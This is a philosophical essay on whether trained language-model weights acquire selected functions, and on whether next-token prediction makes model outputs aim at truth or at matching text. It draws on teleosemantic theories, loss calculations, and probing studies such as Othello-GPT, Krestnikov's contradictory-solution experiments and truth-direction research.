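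Someone who thinks functions require copying could still assign them to weights through Millikan's account of derived functions, on which a new item gets its function from the mechanism that made it. Engineers have copied gradient descent from one project to the next because it lowers loss, so the method has a selected function, and the weights could derive theirs from it. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, notes that Garson and Papineau offer the retention account to cover learned behaviour that they think Millikan's theory misses. For a trained network, the retention account and Millikan's derived functions give much the same results.

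If selection doesn't require copying, an account of function needs another way to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Soft rocks wear away before hard ones, so the hard ones remain because they are hard, but withstanding erosion is not the function of their hardness. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, therefore defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Critics have attacked this appeal to populations, but it does seem to separate weights from rocks, because what happens to one weight depends on what the others contribute. If the toy network also had a weight that counted in every passage, and that weight already brought the probability of "blind" to 0.6, the pushes on *a* would cancel out while *a* was still 0, and *a* would stay there. Weights still fit Garson's definition awkwardly, because training changes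 a weight's value and does not remove the weight, so the "individuals" would have to be values or patterns of weights.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the patterns in a network's random starting weights as the population that selection acts on. The weights contain many patterns by chance, and gradient descent strengthens those that reduce error and weakens the rest. This account fits large networks better than small ones, which may start with few useful patterns.

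It is less clear what alternatives a trained network was selected over. Buller points out that Millikan explicitly requires selection of one item over alternatives, while some of Neander's formulations do not. As *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, a network's architecture defines a set of networks with the same structure and different weights, and training searches this set for one with a low loss. But almost all of these networks are never built, so the trained network cannot have been selected over them. The actual alternatives are the network's own earlier states. In the toy network, the value 0.2 replaced 0, just as the infant's louder cry replaced the quieter one. If alternatives tried one after another are enough for selection in the infant's case, they should be enough in the network's.

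Gradient descent still differs from evolution in that it edits unsuccessful variants instead of eliminating them. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial difference is that mutations are random, while weights move towards lower loss. They argue that this doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes supply a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They are right that the source of a variant is irrelevant. If mutations in frogs had tended to improve their eyes, selection would still have kept the better eyes because they helped frogs catch food.

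But their reply does not deal with a further difficulty. A selected function has to rest on what earlier items actually did, and the program moved *a* to 0.2 because it calculated what a slightly larger value *would* do, before the value 0.2 had done anything. The later steps supply the missing history. Whenever "Bats are" comes up again, the current value of *a* affects the probability, and the next correction depends on the result. After *a* has stayed near 0.41 for thousands of steps, its past effects explain why it is still there. The last correction has no such history, like a new mutation in a newborn animal, but it is usually tiny.

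On Shea's theory, we need not decide whether gradient descent is selection in the strict sense, because learning from feedback is a source of functions alongside natural selection. Without a rationale for this list of sources, one could add the leaking gas hose to it. According to Butlin, Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it develops complex systems that can bring about outcomes robustly, especially by using representations. Training does this for a network, and nothing comparable happened to the hose. This rationale seems a better basis for attributing functions to a network than the analogy with evolution. Someone who keeps Millikan's requirement of copying and rejects derived functions can still deny that weights have functions, but would also have to deny that most of what a person learns has functions.

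### Parts that nobody designed

Hurshman's 2024 article "Do opaque algorithms have functions?" casts doubt on the idea that a network's parts get their functions from its engineers, as a watch's spring gets its function from a watchmaker who knows what it does. As *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) summarises the argument, the components of an opaque neural network do not have functions derived from intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. AlexNet's engineers, for example, did not decide which units would respond to pandas, and could have trained the network without knowing that any would.

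This argument concerns functions that come from intentions, so it does not show that the parts lack selected functions. If anything, it makes training more important, since without a history of selection such parts might have no functions they could fail to perform. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), on explainable AI, describes a network's components as performing specific functions and recommends taking the network apart to find what each contributes. But this is close to Cummins's notion of function. Taking a network apart can reveal that a unit responds to both pandas and black-and-white footballs without revealing which response is a mistake.

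*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* answers Hurshman with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but the paper argues that forming these structures was still the minerals' function because it served the Romans' purpose in using the concrete. It holds that a network's parts can likewise get functions from what people use the system to do, whatever its training history. The example is persuasive against Hurshman but does not count against selection. If Roman builders reused the recipe because earlier harbours had lasted, the minerals were also selected for forming those structures.

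### A network made by chance

Suppose a program fills a file with random numbers and happens to produce exactly the weights of a trained chatbot. This is extraordinarily unlikely, but the resulting network would be a digital Swampman, and a theory that relies on history has to account for it. The network answers every question as the trained one does. On a selection-based theory, though, none of its parts has a function, so if it outputs "Bats are blind", it has not failed at anything it was supposed to do.

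A copy of the trained chatbot also has an identical file, but it exists because the original weights lowered the loss, so it inherits their functions. Garson accepts the general principle behind this result, that a trait's function depends entirely on its history. Butlin draws a similar conclusion about agency. One could use supervised learning to train a network to copy every move of a game-playing system that learned from rewards. Butlin denies that the imitator is an agent, because its training was not sensitive to what each move made possible later.

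These verdicts are less damaging than they may look, because the chance-made network's present structure is enough to explain how it answers questions. Its history matters for explaining why it has that structure: it got its weights by luck, whereas the trained network has them because they were useful. The drawback is that a user cannot tell from the file alone whether a false answer is a malfunction.

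The chance-made network could also acquire functions later, though not merely by being used. Davidson's double learns from what happens to him, whereas developers often freeze a model's weights before they release it. Suppose they continue training the chance-made network on the original corpus, and that its loss is already about as low as it can get. The weights will hardly move, but they will now stay where they are because of their effects, since training would have changed them if they had predicted badly. On the retention account, the weights gain functions even though they barely change. Similarly, a useful new mutation acquires a function as it spreads, without any change in the gene itself.

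### A copied model with a new job

Conversely, a model can be put to a new use without further training. A zoo might copy a model trained only to predict web text and use it to write signs for visitors. If the model produces "Bats are blind", the zoo doesn't get the true sign it wanted, but the weights may have done exactly what they were kept for, because people often continue "Bats are" that way. On a selection-based theory, the sign has failed but the weights have not, since neither copying them nor the zoo's wishes gave them a new function.

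A new history could change the model's functions. If the zoo trains the model further on accurate descriptions of animals, the resulting weights will owe their values partly to that training, and some may lose their old functions, as penguins' flippers lost the function of flight. The zoo could also test a hundred models and copy the one that writes the fewest false signs. This would be selection among actual rivals, and it could give the chosen model as a whole the function of writing true signs. We could infer much less about the functions of the model's parts, because most of them would come along with the rest, as the green colour came along with the small balls in Sober's toy.

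### Three things called "the objective"

Someone who says that the zoo's model is doing what its objective requires could be talking about any of these:

- *What the designers wanted*. They may have hoped for a model that knows about animals.
- *The signal that the training program computed*. For "Bats are blind", this was the loss at "blind", together with the slopes calculated from it.
- *The features of the world that caused the signal*. People had written that bats are blind, and they wrote it because they believed the folklore, or were repeating a joke, or were quoting it to correct it.

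A selection-based theory has to derive functions from the signal and its causes. The designers' hopes affect the weights only by affecting which signal the program computes, so by Sober's test they make no difference once the signal is fixed. Two teams that train identical networks on the same passages in the same order, with the same starting weights and settings, will get the same weights even if one team wants an honest adviser and the other a convincing liar. If one team keeps its hopes but changes the passages, its weights will change. Garson likewise holds that a function does not consist in anybody's mental states, even where the selection involved minds, as when people choose which artefacts to keep.

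The weights would also be the same if different facts had somehow produced an identical signal. If the test ruled out the world for that reason, it would also rule out food as the content of the frog's signal. Food affected the frog's evolution only by affecting how many offspring its ancestors left, yet no one in the dispute about frogs thinks that the signal means "offspring". Loss plays the role in training that reproductive success plays in evolution. It determines what stays, but explaining why a particular mechanism lowered the loss requires mentioning what the mechanism responded to and what made the response useful.

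This also counts against the narrow sense of the *determination thesis*, which holds that a shared formula is enough for a shared aim. A formula provides a training signal only when it is applied to data. Training with cross-entropy on an encyclopedia and on ghost stories can preserve different mechanisms for different reasons, so a selection-based theory gives no grounds for expecting the outputs to share an aim. The wide sense, which includes the corpus, is more plausible, but a corpus has many causes. For example, "blind" appears after "Bats are" because of writing habits, which come from beliefs about bats and sometimes from bats themselves.

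## What next-token prediction selects for

Pretraining has nothing to work with except text, and several philosophers infer from this that a pretrained model's statements do not aim at truth. For a model that has had no fine-tuning, the argument goes like this:

1. Pretraining keeps or changes the model's weights according to how well its predictions match the training text.
2. Matching the text is not the same as being true. "Bats are blind" is false, but people often write it.
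3. So pretraining selects outputs for matching the text, and not for being true.
4. The function of an output is to do what pretraining selected such outputs for.
5. So a false sentence that people are likely to write is not a failure by the output's own function.

If the model also has no goal of telling the truth, its outputs do not aim at truth. Few people would dispute the first two premises. But the third does not follow from them, because selection can favour two different things at once, as it favoured hearts for both pumping blood and delivering oxygen. The argument needs a reason to think that truth is not related to prediction as oxygen delivery is to pumping blood.

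The argument also needs an account of how a sentence gets its function, since pretraining adjusts probabilities, and a sentence appears only when a program later draws words from them. The sentence's function must therefore derive from the predictor's. If 70 per cent of texts describe bats as blind and the model gives "blind" a probability of 70 per cent, the model is working properly whichever word the program draws. On this view, whether a sentence is true does not determine whether it is a success or a failure.

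### Three versions of the argument

Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) applies the argument to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Butlin starts with what a whole system is supposed to do and works out what information it needs. A medical chatbot that is supposed to recommend treatment has to keep track of the user's symptoms, so it may well have internal states that represent rashes. GPT-3 is supposed to continue text in a likely way, and for that it seems to need only information about words. Butlin concludes that it can represent the word "skin" but not skin, and that it has no *world-involving content* (content about things outside language).

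This conclusion is stronger than the argument requires. If it is right, the state behind the output "Bats are blind" may represent only that "blind" is a likely next word, which is true. Such a state could even aim at truth, but it would be aiming at a truth about text rather than about bats.

GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, without any helpful context. Butlin points out that likely sequences of words are correlated with facts. If GPT-3 correctly answers that Richard I was king of England immediately before John, it may represent that John succeeded Richard, or only that sentences to this effect are common. He prefers the second explanation, partly because he expects GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions. That reason is weak by itself, since a person who learned history from bad books would repeat misconceptions too. It would be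 stronger evidence if the model said that bats are blind after a page of folklore and that they can see after a page of zoology. But a zoologist asked to guess how each book continues would also switch answers, and she can certainly think about bats. Her guesses have content about the world even though they don't aim at the truth about bats.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to Butlin's distinction between language models and chatbots. If fine-tuning leaves a pretrained model unchanged because the model was already optimal, the weights before and after are identical, yet on Butlin's view only the fine-tuned model might refer to skin. Every theory that derives functions from history has this unwelcome consequence, and anyone who accepts what such a theory implies about a network made by chance has already accepted it.

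Shanahan's version depends less on how a model was trained than on what it does when it runs. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares three prompts. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". Given an unfinished sentence about where Tolkien's hero Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed, it adds "the Shire". To a reader, these are a fact about the world, a line from a nursery rhyme and a fact within a story. The model does the same thing each time: it generates likely words. Shanahan therefore thinks that, in an important sense, someone who asks the model about the Moon is really asking which words usually follow the prompt.

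Shanahan also considers the reply that training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge. He answers that no such mechanism could be sensitive to whether the predicted words are true, because the bare model has no access to anything outside language to check them against. This goes too far, because a mechanism can be sensitive to truth indirectly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learns to separate true from false statements because true statements tend to occur together.

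In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies that he meant a chatbot cannot have beliefs because it is just a next-token predictor, as some readers had thought. He is concerned with when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". A simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot and see whether it is full of water, and he regards finding things out in this way as the original setting for talk of belief. On his view, the word becomes more appropriate as developers add images, web pages or a robot's body to the bare model. His view therefore gives little support to the claim that a system cannot have beliefs if its core is a next-token predictor.

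Two later papers restate the argument more bluntly. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) says that language models aim to model the distribution of tokens in text, not to evaluate truth. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because developers train models to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs the models have are about correlations between tokens, and any intentions they have are to predict the missing token. The same reasoning would imply that all of a frog's internal states are about its offspring, because natural selection favors frogs that reproduce.

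The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater are among the critics who apply Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to chatbots. In 2024 they distinguished *hard* bullshit, in which a speaker intends to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, from *soft* bullshit, in which the speaker is indifferent to truth but has no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because either it has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to convey truths, or its intentions reflect its design, and its makers designed it to produce convincing text. They grant that true sentences will be likelier than false ones if people are usually right, and that this might make ChatGPT more accurate than chance, but they think it would still be indifferent to truth.

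The first half of this argument leaves out functions. A zoo's sign has no intentions, but it fails at its function if it is false. Hicks and his colleagues also recognize that indifference to truth is not enough for bullshit, since a rock is indifferent to truth and produces none. ChatGPT differs, on their account, because it produces text that looks like sincere statements, and a process much like artificial selection shaped it to do so. Their case therefore depends on the third premise of the general argument, which is about what the process selected for.

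### Why matching the text costs least

The best support for that premise is mathematical. If a fraction *q* of texts continue a passage with "blind", and the model gives "blind" a probability of *p*, the average loss *L* = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*) has the slope

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = -\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The denominator is positive for any *p* between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as *p* rises towards *q* and increases once *p* passes *q*. The best predictor therefore matches the text.

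Suppose that 70 per cent of texts continue a passage with "bats are blind" and 30 per cent with "bats can see", and that each continuation counts as a single token. The average losses below are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Probability of "bats are blind" | Probability of "bats can see" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.39 |
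| 1% | 99% | 3.23 |

A model that is almost certain of the truth has more than five times the loss of one that matches the proportions in the text. Near-certainty about the falsehood is also worse than matching, so the loss does not favour falsehood as such. If the proportions were reversed, the two near-certain models would swap losses, and the best model would give the truth a probability of 70 per cent. Kalai and Vempala have argued on related grounds that a well-calibrated model must sometimes produce falsehoods.

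A real model can use everything that comes before the prediction. Suppose a quarter of the texts are zoological, and only 10 per cent of these say that bats are blind, while 90 per cent of the rest do. The overall figure is still 70 per cent. But a model that can tell the two kinds of text apart, and predicts 10 per cent in one and 90 per cent in the other, lowers its average loss from 0.61 to about 0.33. Training will therefore tend to preserve whatever helps the model recognise a zoologist, such as a response to Latin names, and whatever helps it recognise someone who believes the folklore. It will favour imitating both.

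Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, states that if a model could compute any function, it would minimise the loss by giving each token a probability equal to the frequency with which it follows the passage in the corpus. Actual models do this only in part. Izzo compared the predictions of Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion weights, with frequencies in their training text, using a sample of rare and common passages of many lengths. The match was almost perfect for about 20 per cent of the sample, but many other predictions differed widely from the frequencies. Large discrepancies occurred even in common passages, when these had a broad spread of continuations. Agreement generally improved with larger models and more training.

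Some of the disagreement comes from chance, since the data order and starting weights vary between training runs. But when Izzo compared separate runs, the larger models differed less from each other than they did, on average, from the text. Much of their departure from the frequencies must therefore have a systematic cause, such as the network's architecture or the training method. So two models with the same objective can agree closely on a prediction that the objective does not favour.

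A real predictor also differs from the ideal one. Most passages longer than about 20 tokens occur only once in a corpus, and a model minimises the loss on such a passage by memorising the one token that followed it. This gives no guidance for a passage that has never occurred. Søgaard points out that models can memorise only a small part of their training text, so they have to find another way to guess, and he thinks that such guessing requires semantics. He also observes that inferring that a model lacks meaning because its objective is purely syntactic tacitly assumes that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. He considers it an empirical question whether a system trained on syntax can acquire semantics.

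Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, likewise denies that the training task alone shows that models are blind to meaning. The numerical representations of words that models learn are useful for many other tasks that involve meaning, such as translation and working out which sense of a word a sentence uses. This is a good reply to the view that predictors can capture only surface patterns. It is less effective against the claim about aims, because an effect can be useful without having been selected for. For example, a heart's thumping helps doctors find disease, but it was not selected for that.

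### Changing the facts and changing the text

Sober's test seems to support the third premise. If bats really were blind but the corpus were unchanged, training would produce the same weights. If the facts about bats stayed the same but the proportions in the text were reversed, training would produce different weights, and a model that matched the new text would give "bats can see" a probability of 70 per cent. By this test, a model that outputs truths after training on an encyclopedia is like the toy that delivers green balls, because training selected *for* likely sentences and this resulted in selection *of* true ones.

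The obvious reply is that the facts helped to produce the text. To keep the text fixed while the facts change, one has to imagine cutting the connection between bats and what people write about them. A fairer test would let the text change with the facts. If Lyon were the capital of France, people would have written that it was, and the weights would be different. If bats were blind, zoologists would stop writing that they can see, and "blind" would follow in more than 70 per cent of texts. The facts are therefore distant causes of the loss, but their influence varies with the subject, since there was never a fact about where Frodo went apart from what Tolkien decided to write.

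The same defence worked for the frog's food, which affected evolution only through the number of offspring. But the food matters after the frog's signal occurs, because a correct signal gets the frog a fly that nourishes it and helps it breed. When a model predicts "blind", the program compares the prediction with the next token, and what follows depends on that comparison. Any effect the bats had came before training began, and once the text exists, the truth of a prediction adds nothing to its success.

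For single sentences, this makes the reply weaker than it looks. The fact that Paris is the capital of France can explain both why people wrote "Paris" and why the prediction "Paris" is true, but the prediction succeeds because people wrote "Paris". Facts may explain more of a model's success on passages that nobody has written before, if the model has an internal mechanism that works because it fits the facts.

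### How theories of content treat distant causes

Copying a map raises the same difficulty. Suppose a mapmaker surveys Paris and leaves out a street, and an apprentice copies the map without visiting the city. The copy matches the original exactly but is wrong about the street. If meaning is what a thing has been optimised to reflect, as Demski proposes, the apprentice's map reflects the first map. Whether it also reflects Paris depends on whether optimisation counts when it passes through an intermediate step, which Demski's slogan does not settle. In the case of the bats, some of the writers had not checked the facts themselves either.

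Millikan's theory gives a clearer answer, which is that the state behind "Bats are blind" is about text. The parts of the network that turn internal states into predictions are the consumers of those states, and training preserved those parts because they lowered the loss. They succeed with this state because "blind" often comes next, whatever bats' eyesight is like. In the same way, the frog's signal is about food on her theory, not about the frog's offspring. Papineau's theory has a similar result if we count a prediction as an action, because the next token, not the bat, guarantees the prediction's success.

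Neander allows states to represent some distant causes, such as the fly that a frog detects through light. A network might similarly respond to bats by responding to words about them. But a fly has to be present to reflect the light, whereas people write about bats when none are nearby. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises this problem for the suggestion that a model's states correlate with words like "coconut", which in turn correlate with coconuts. People often talk about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional. On Neander's theory, a network's states could more easily represent features of the writer, such as being a zoologist, because those features shape the particular text the network receives.

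In Dretske's sense, a sign can indicate only what is true. Bats are not blind, so the frequency of "bats are blind" in a text cannot indicate that they are, though it can indicate what people write or believe. The frequency of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" may indicate both the fact and people's habit of writing it. It is therefore hard to tell from Dretske's theory which link in the causal chain the model represents, as it was with the magnetic bacteria.

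On Shea's theory, whether a model's internal states represent the world depends on whether the model succeeds by using a relation between those states and the world. Williams warns against inferring this too quickly from the finding that a model's states mirror some structure in the world. The states may mirror the structure of language, which itself mirrors the world, and the match with language may explain the model's performance more directly. Williams still takes seriously the possibility that models trained only on text have states that represent the world. The prediction objective would then not settle what a model's internal states represent, even if predicting a false but likely sentence doesn't count as an error.

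### Training on contradictory solutions

It is hard to test what prediction favours using text about bats, because nobody knows exactly how often each claim occurs or what appears alongside it. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch on 5,000 artificial mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of texts the errors were random, so a solution might simplify 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In another, each type of problem had its own false rule that produced all the errors, such as always expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*.

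Correct and wrong solutions were equally common, so a model that matched their frequencies would give half its probability to each kind. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong solution his program could have generated, then calculated the correct solution's share of the combined probability of correct and wrong solutions. A share of 50 per cent means the model favours neither kind.

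| Number of weights | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against one false rule | Correct share against one false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The largest of these models favoured the correct solution when the errors were random, but no model favoured it when the errors followed one false rule. The false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter sequences tend to receive more probability. The results slightly below 50 per cent in the third column are therefore not evidence that the models favour solutions for being false, and they move closer to 50 when the lengths are equal.

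The low figures for small models and random errors are also misleading. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million weights that had seen only correct solutions gave them a share of just 64.1 per cent, because it spread much of its probability over answers it had never seen. A model with 86 million weights gave them 99.7 per cent. A small model might therefore have a slight preference for truth that this measure cannot detect.

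In the current version of the paper, Krestnikov no longer claims that models filter out false systems more strongly when those systems take longer to describe, that consistent errors beat the truth, or that a preference for truth appears at every model size. In the first version, he had compared the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, which made the preference for truth look much larger. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and divides the rest evenly among twelve errors. Each error gets about 4 per cent, so the correct solution wins every comparison, even though it is no more probable than the errors combined. When Krestnikov went from one false rule to two, the correct solution's success rate in such comparisons rose from 47 to 79 per cent, but its share of the total probability barely changed.

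A later experiment lowered the share by making the errors predictable. Krestnikov kept the list of possible errors the same and changed how the training text picked one of them. When the choice was random, models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion weights gave the correct solution a share of about 55 to 57 per cent. When the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, which a model could learn, the share fell to between 43 and 45 per cent. It stayed close to 50 per cent when the choice depended on two or three digits and was harder to learn. When the only alternative to the correct solution was the error that the text had used, the correct solution still received about 65 per cent or more in most cases, so the models had not simply switched to the false answers. Krestnikov's data cannot rule out that the share fell because the models were less confident in the correct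 solution.

These results support the third premise of the argument but also complicate it. The errors were equally false in both conditions and only their predictability changed, so falsehood cannot explain the difference in results. The training objective does not explain the bias against random errors either. A model that cannot predict which error will appear still minimises its loss by assigning 50 per cent probability to the correct solution and spreading the rest over the errors. A share of 59 per cent is higher than that, so the excess must come from the way such networks learn. Krestnikov began with the idea that networks are biased towards whatever they can compress, but he now treats this as a motivation for the experiments and not as something they established.

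Models can easily learn to favour a false answer over the correct one when the errors are consistent and more frequent. When 70 per cent of the solutions in the training texts followed a false rule, the smallest models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 85 per cent of cases. Random errors have less effect. When there were four of them for every correct solution, models with 86 million weights gave the correct solution a probability of about 36 per cent, rather than the 20 per cent that would match its frequency.

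The finding about consistent errors has one exception. When a false rule altered only the first multiplication in each solution, the models with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 55.6 per cent, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The models are much smaller than commercial ones, about which he makes no claims. The failure to filter consistent errors is not limited to mathematics. In a test with Wikipedia paragraphs, models showed no preference for the original text over a version that consistently replaced France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo.

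If large models behave similarly, training on prediction should correct for some human errors better than others. People who misremember the date of an obscure battle will probably give many different dates, so a model may come to favour the right one even if most of the dates given are wrong. People who are wrong about bats nearly all make the same mistake, so a model may be more likely to learn it.

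## Representations of the world that arise without being an explicit target

A model could predict a history book by learning which words tend to follow which, but it might do better by keeping track of who fought whom and when. If so, training could preserve part of the network because that part represents something in the world, even though the loss depends only on tokens. This possibility is the main alternative to inferring a model's aims from its objective.

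Training could give parts of a network the function of representing the world, even if that is not an explicit target. Natural selection kept hearts because they helped animals survive and breed, but the heart's function is to pump blood. Similarly, every weight that training preserved for its effects helped to lower the loss, but one group of weights may have done so by registering whether a bracket is still open, and another by registering where Warsaw is. The analogy shows only that such functions are possible, but whether a network has them depends on what its parts do.

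### The argument from pretraining

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the lists of numbers inside a model could be about anything beyond text. On their account, an internal state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and a history of selection or learning has given the state the function of carrying it. Without that function, the state could never be wrong.

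They think models can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the training text interacted with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because they have heard about it from others, and a language model extends this chain of testimony.

The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate functions it has, such as using those predictions to describe a real state of affairs. They argue that fine-tuning is the clearest source of world-involving functions, but that pretraining can also supply some. When tracking the hidden causes behind a text is the most efficient way to predict it, training will favour internal states that track those causes. They make this claim only for limited domains. Goldstein and Levinstein give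 the example of a physics textbook, which a model could predict better if it had some internal grasp of physics.

Grindrod objects that a model could also learn to predict a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would presumably do this well, so good prediction doesn't require world-involving functions. This is right, but it doesn't show that a model lacks such functions when its training text has causes in the world. Similarly, people can memorise nonsense verse, but it doesn't follow that they ignore the meaning when they memorise a recipe. The objection does show that fluent output is poor evidence either way, and that the evidence has to come from inside the network.

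### A board that nobody described

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe, the model learned to put most of its probability on legal moves. To find out how, Li's team trained *probes*, small separate classifiers that try to predict some feature from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

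A probe's success does not prove that the network uses what the probe finds. The activations might merely preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that list. The researchers therefore edited the activations to encode a different board, and the model's predictions changed to match. They also checked for memorisation. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a model trained only on games with three of these openings did equally well on games with the fourth.

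This is a convincing case of a representation that arose without being an explicit training target. Training rewarded only predicting moves, and the edits show that the encoded board affects those predictions, so an inaccurate board would have raised the loss.

The Othello case extends less clearly to bats. In Othello the list of moves completely determines the board, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated property of the text. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves remark that the rules of Othello are essentially a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. The facts about bats, however, are independent of any given text about them, so a network could in principle track either without the other.

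### When a correspondence counts as a representation

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for representations of real places and dates in Llama-2, a family of models that Meta trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of places and events and used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the models' activations. The probes could recover roughly where each place was and when each event happened, and the recovered locations formed a recognisable map of the world when plotted. The same probes worked for both cities and landmarks, and still worked when the researchers reworded the prompts.

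Williams warns that correspondences of this kind are easy to find, because with enough ingenuity one can map almost any structure onto almost any other. Like Shea, he requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence, so that the correspondence explains the system's success at some task. In a rat's brain, for example, cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and on some models of route planning the rat uses this pattern to find a short way to its goal.

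Exploitation has two parts. First, the internal structure has to affect what the system does. Neurons vary slightly in colour, and someone could find a mapping from their shades to objects in the room, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Language models sometimes meet this first condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, some of its layers add a particular list of numbers to the activations, which changes the answer it is forming from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same numbers while the model was processing other countries, this often produced the right capital, such as "Beijing" for China, or at least made it more likely, though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

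Second, the match with the outside structure has to explain why the system succeeds. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to those distances between patterns, their match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

Text-only models appear to fail this second part, because they never do anything with cities except produce words about them. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears the news for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people are likely to write. Williams thinks the history of training determines which of these counts as success, and that for a model that has only been pretrained, success is producing likely words.

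This does not rule out content about Poland, because the model may use facts to predict the likely word. Or it may rely on how often the names of countries and cities occur together. Williams proposes to distinguish these possibilities using cases where the capital is not the city that occurs most often with the country's name. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". An experimenter could adjust a model's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the word pairings more closely, and see which change improves its predictions more.

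In 2023, Chen and colleagues carried out about half of this experiment. They pushed the activations of two pretrained models towards or away from the values for a city's true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models markedly worse at naming the city's country, and pushing them closer helped slightly, so the geographical information affects the answers. But Williams points out that the researchers did not test the rival structure of word pairings, and that they scored the answers by whether they were true, even though a pretrained model succeeds by predicting likely words.

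### Directions that separate true from false

A state that registered whether a sentence is true would be useful on any subject, unlike an internal map of cities, and would bear more directly on whether anything in a network aims at truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same kinds of statement. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes Marks and Tegmark's explanation that such probes may pick out features that were only correlated with truth in their training data, as colour is correlated with size in Sober's toy.

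Marks and Tegmark's own method was very simple. They averaged a model's activations over many true statements, did the same for false ones, and subtracted:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The result is a direction *θ* in the space of possible activations. A new statement counts as true if its activations lie far enough along *θ*. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), such directions carried over to new topics and sentence structures when researchers looked for them in activations that influence the model's output.

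Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three mistaken assumptions behind this and similar methods:

- *Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line.* A model may have no information at all about a statement, and a probe with only two answers has to call it true or false anyway.
- *Human labels show what the model has learned.* A model that has absorbed the folklore about bats may represent "Bats are blind" much as it represents "Paris is in France", while the experimenter labels the first false and the second true.
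- *The signal sits at the last word or full stop.* It may appear earlier in the sentence and fade before the end.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models on more than 22,000 statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were true, some were false, and some used invented names, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. Common probes did not find a reliable direction that transferred from one kind of statement to another, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then used their own probe, which has three possible answers and searches the whole sentence. They found separate signals for true, false and neither, and the signal for falsehood was not just the reverse of the one for truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial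 resemblance.

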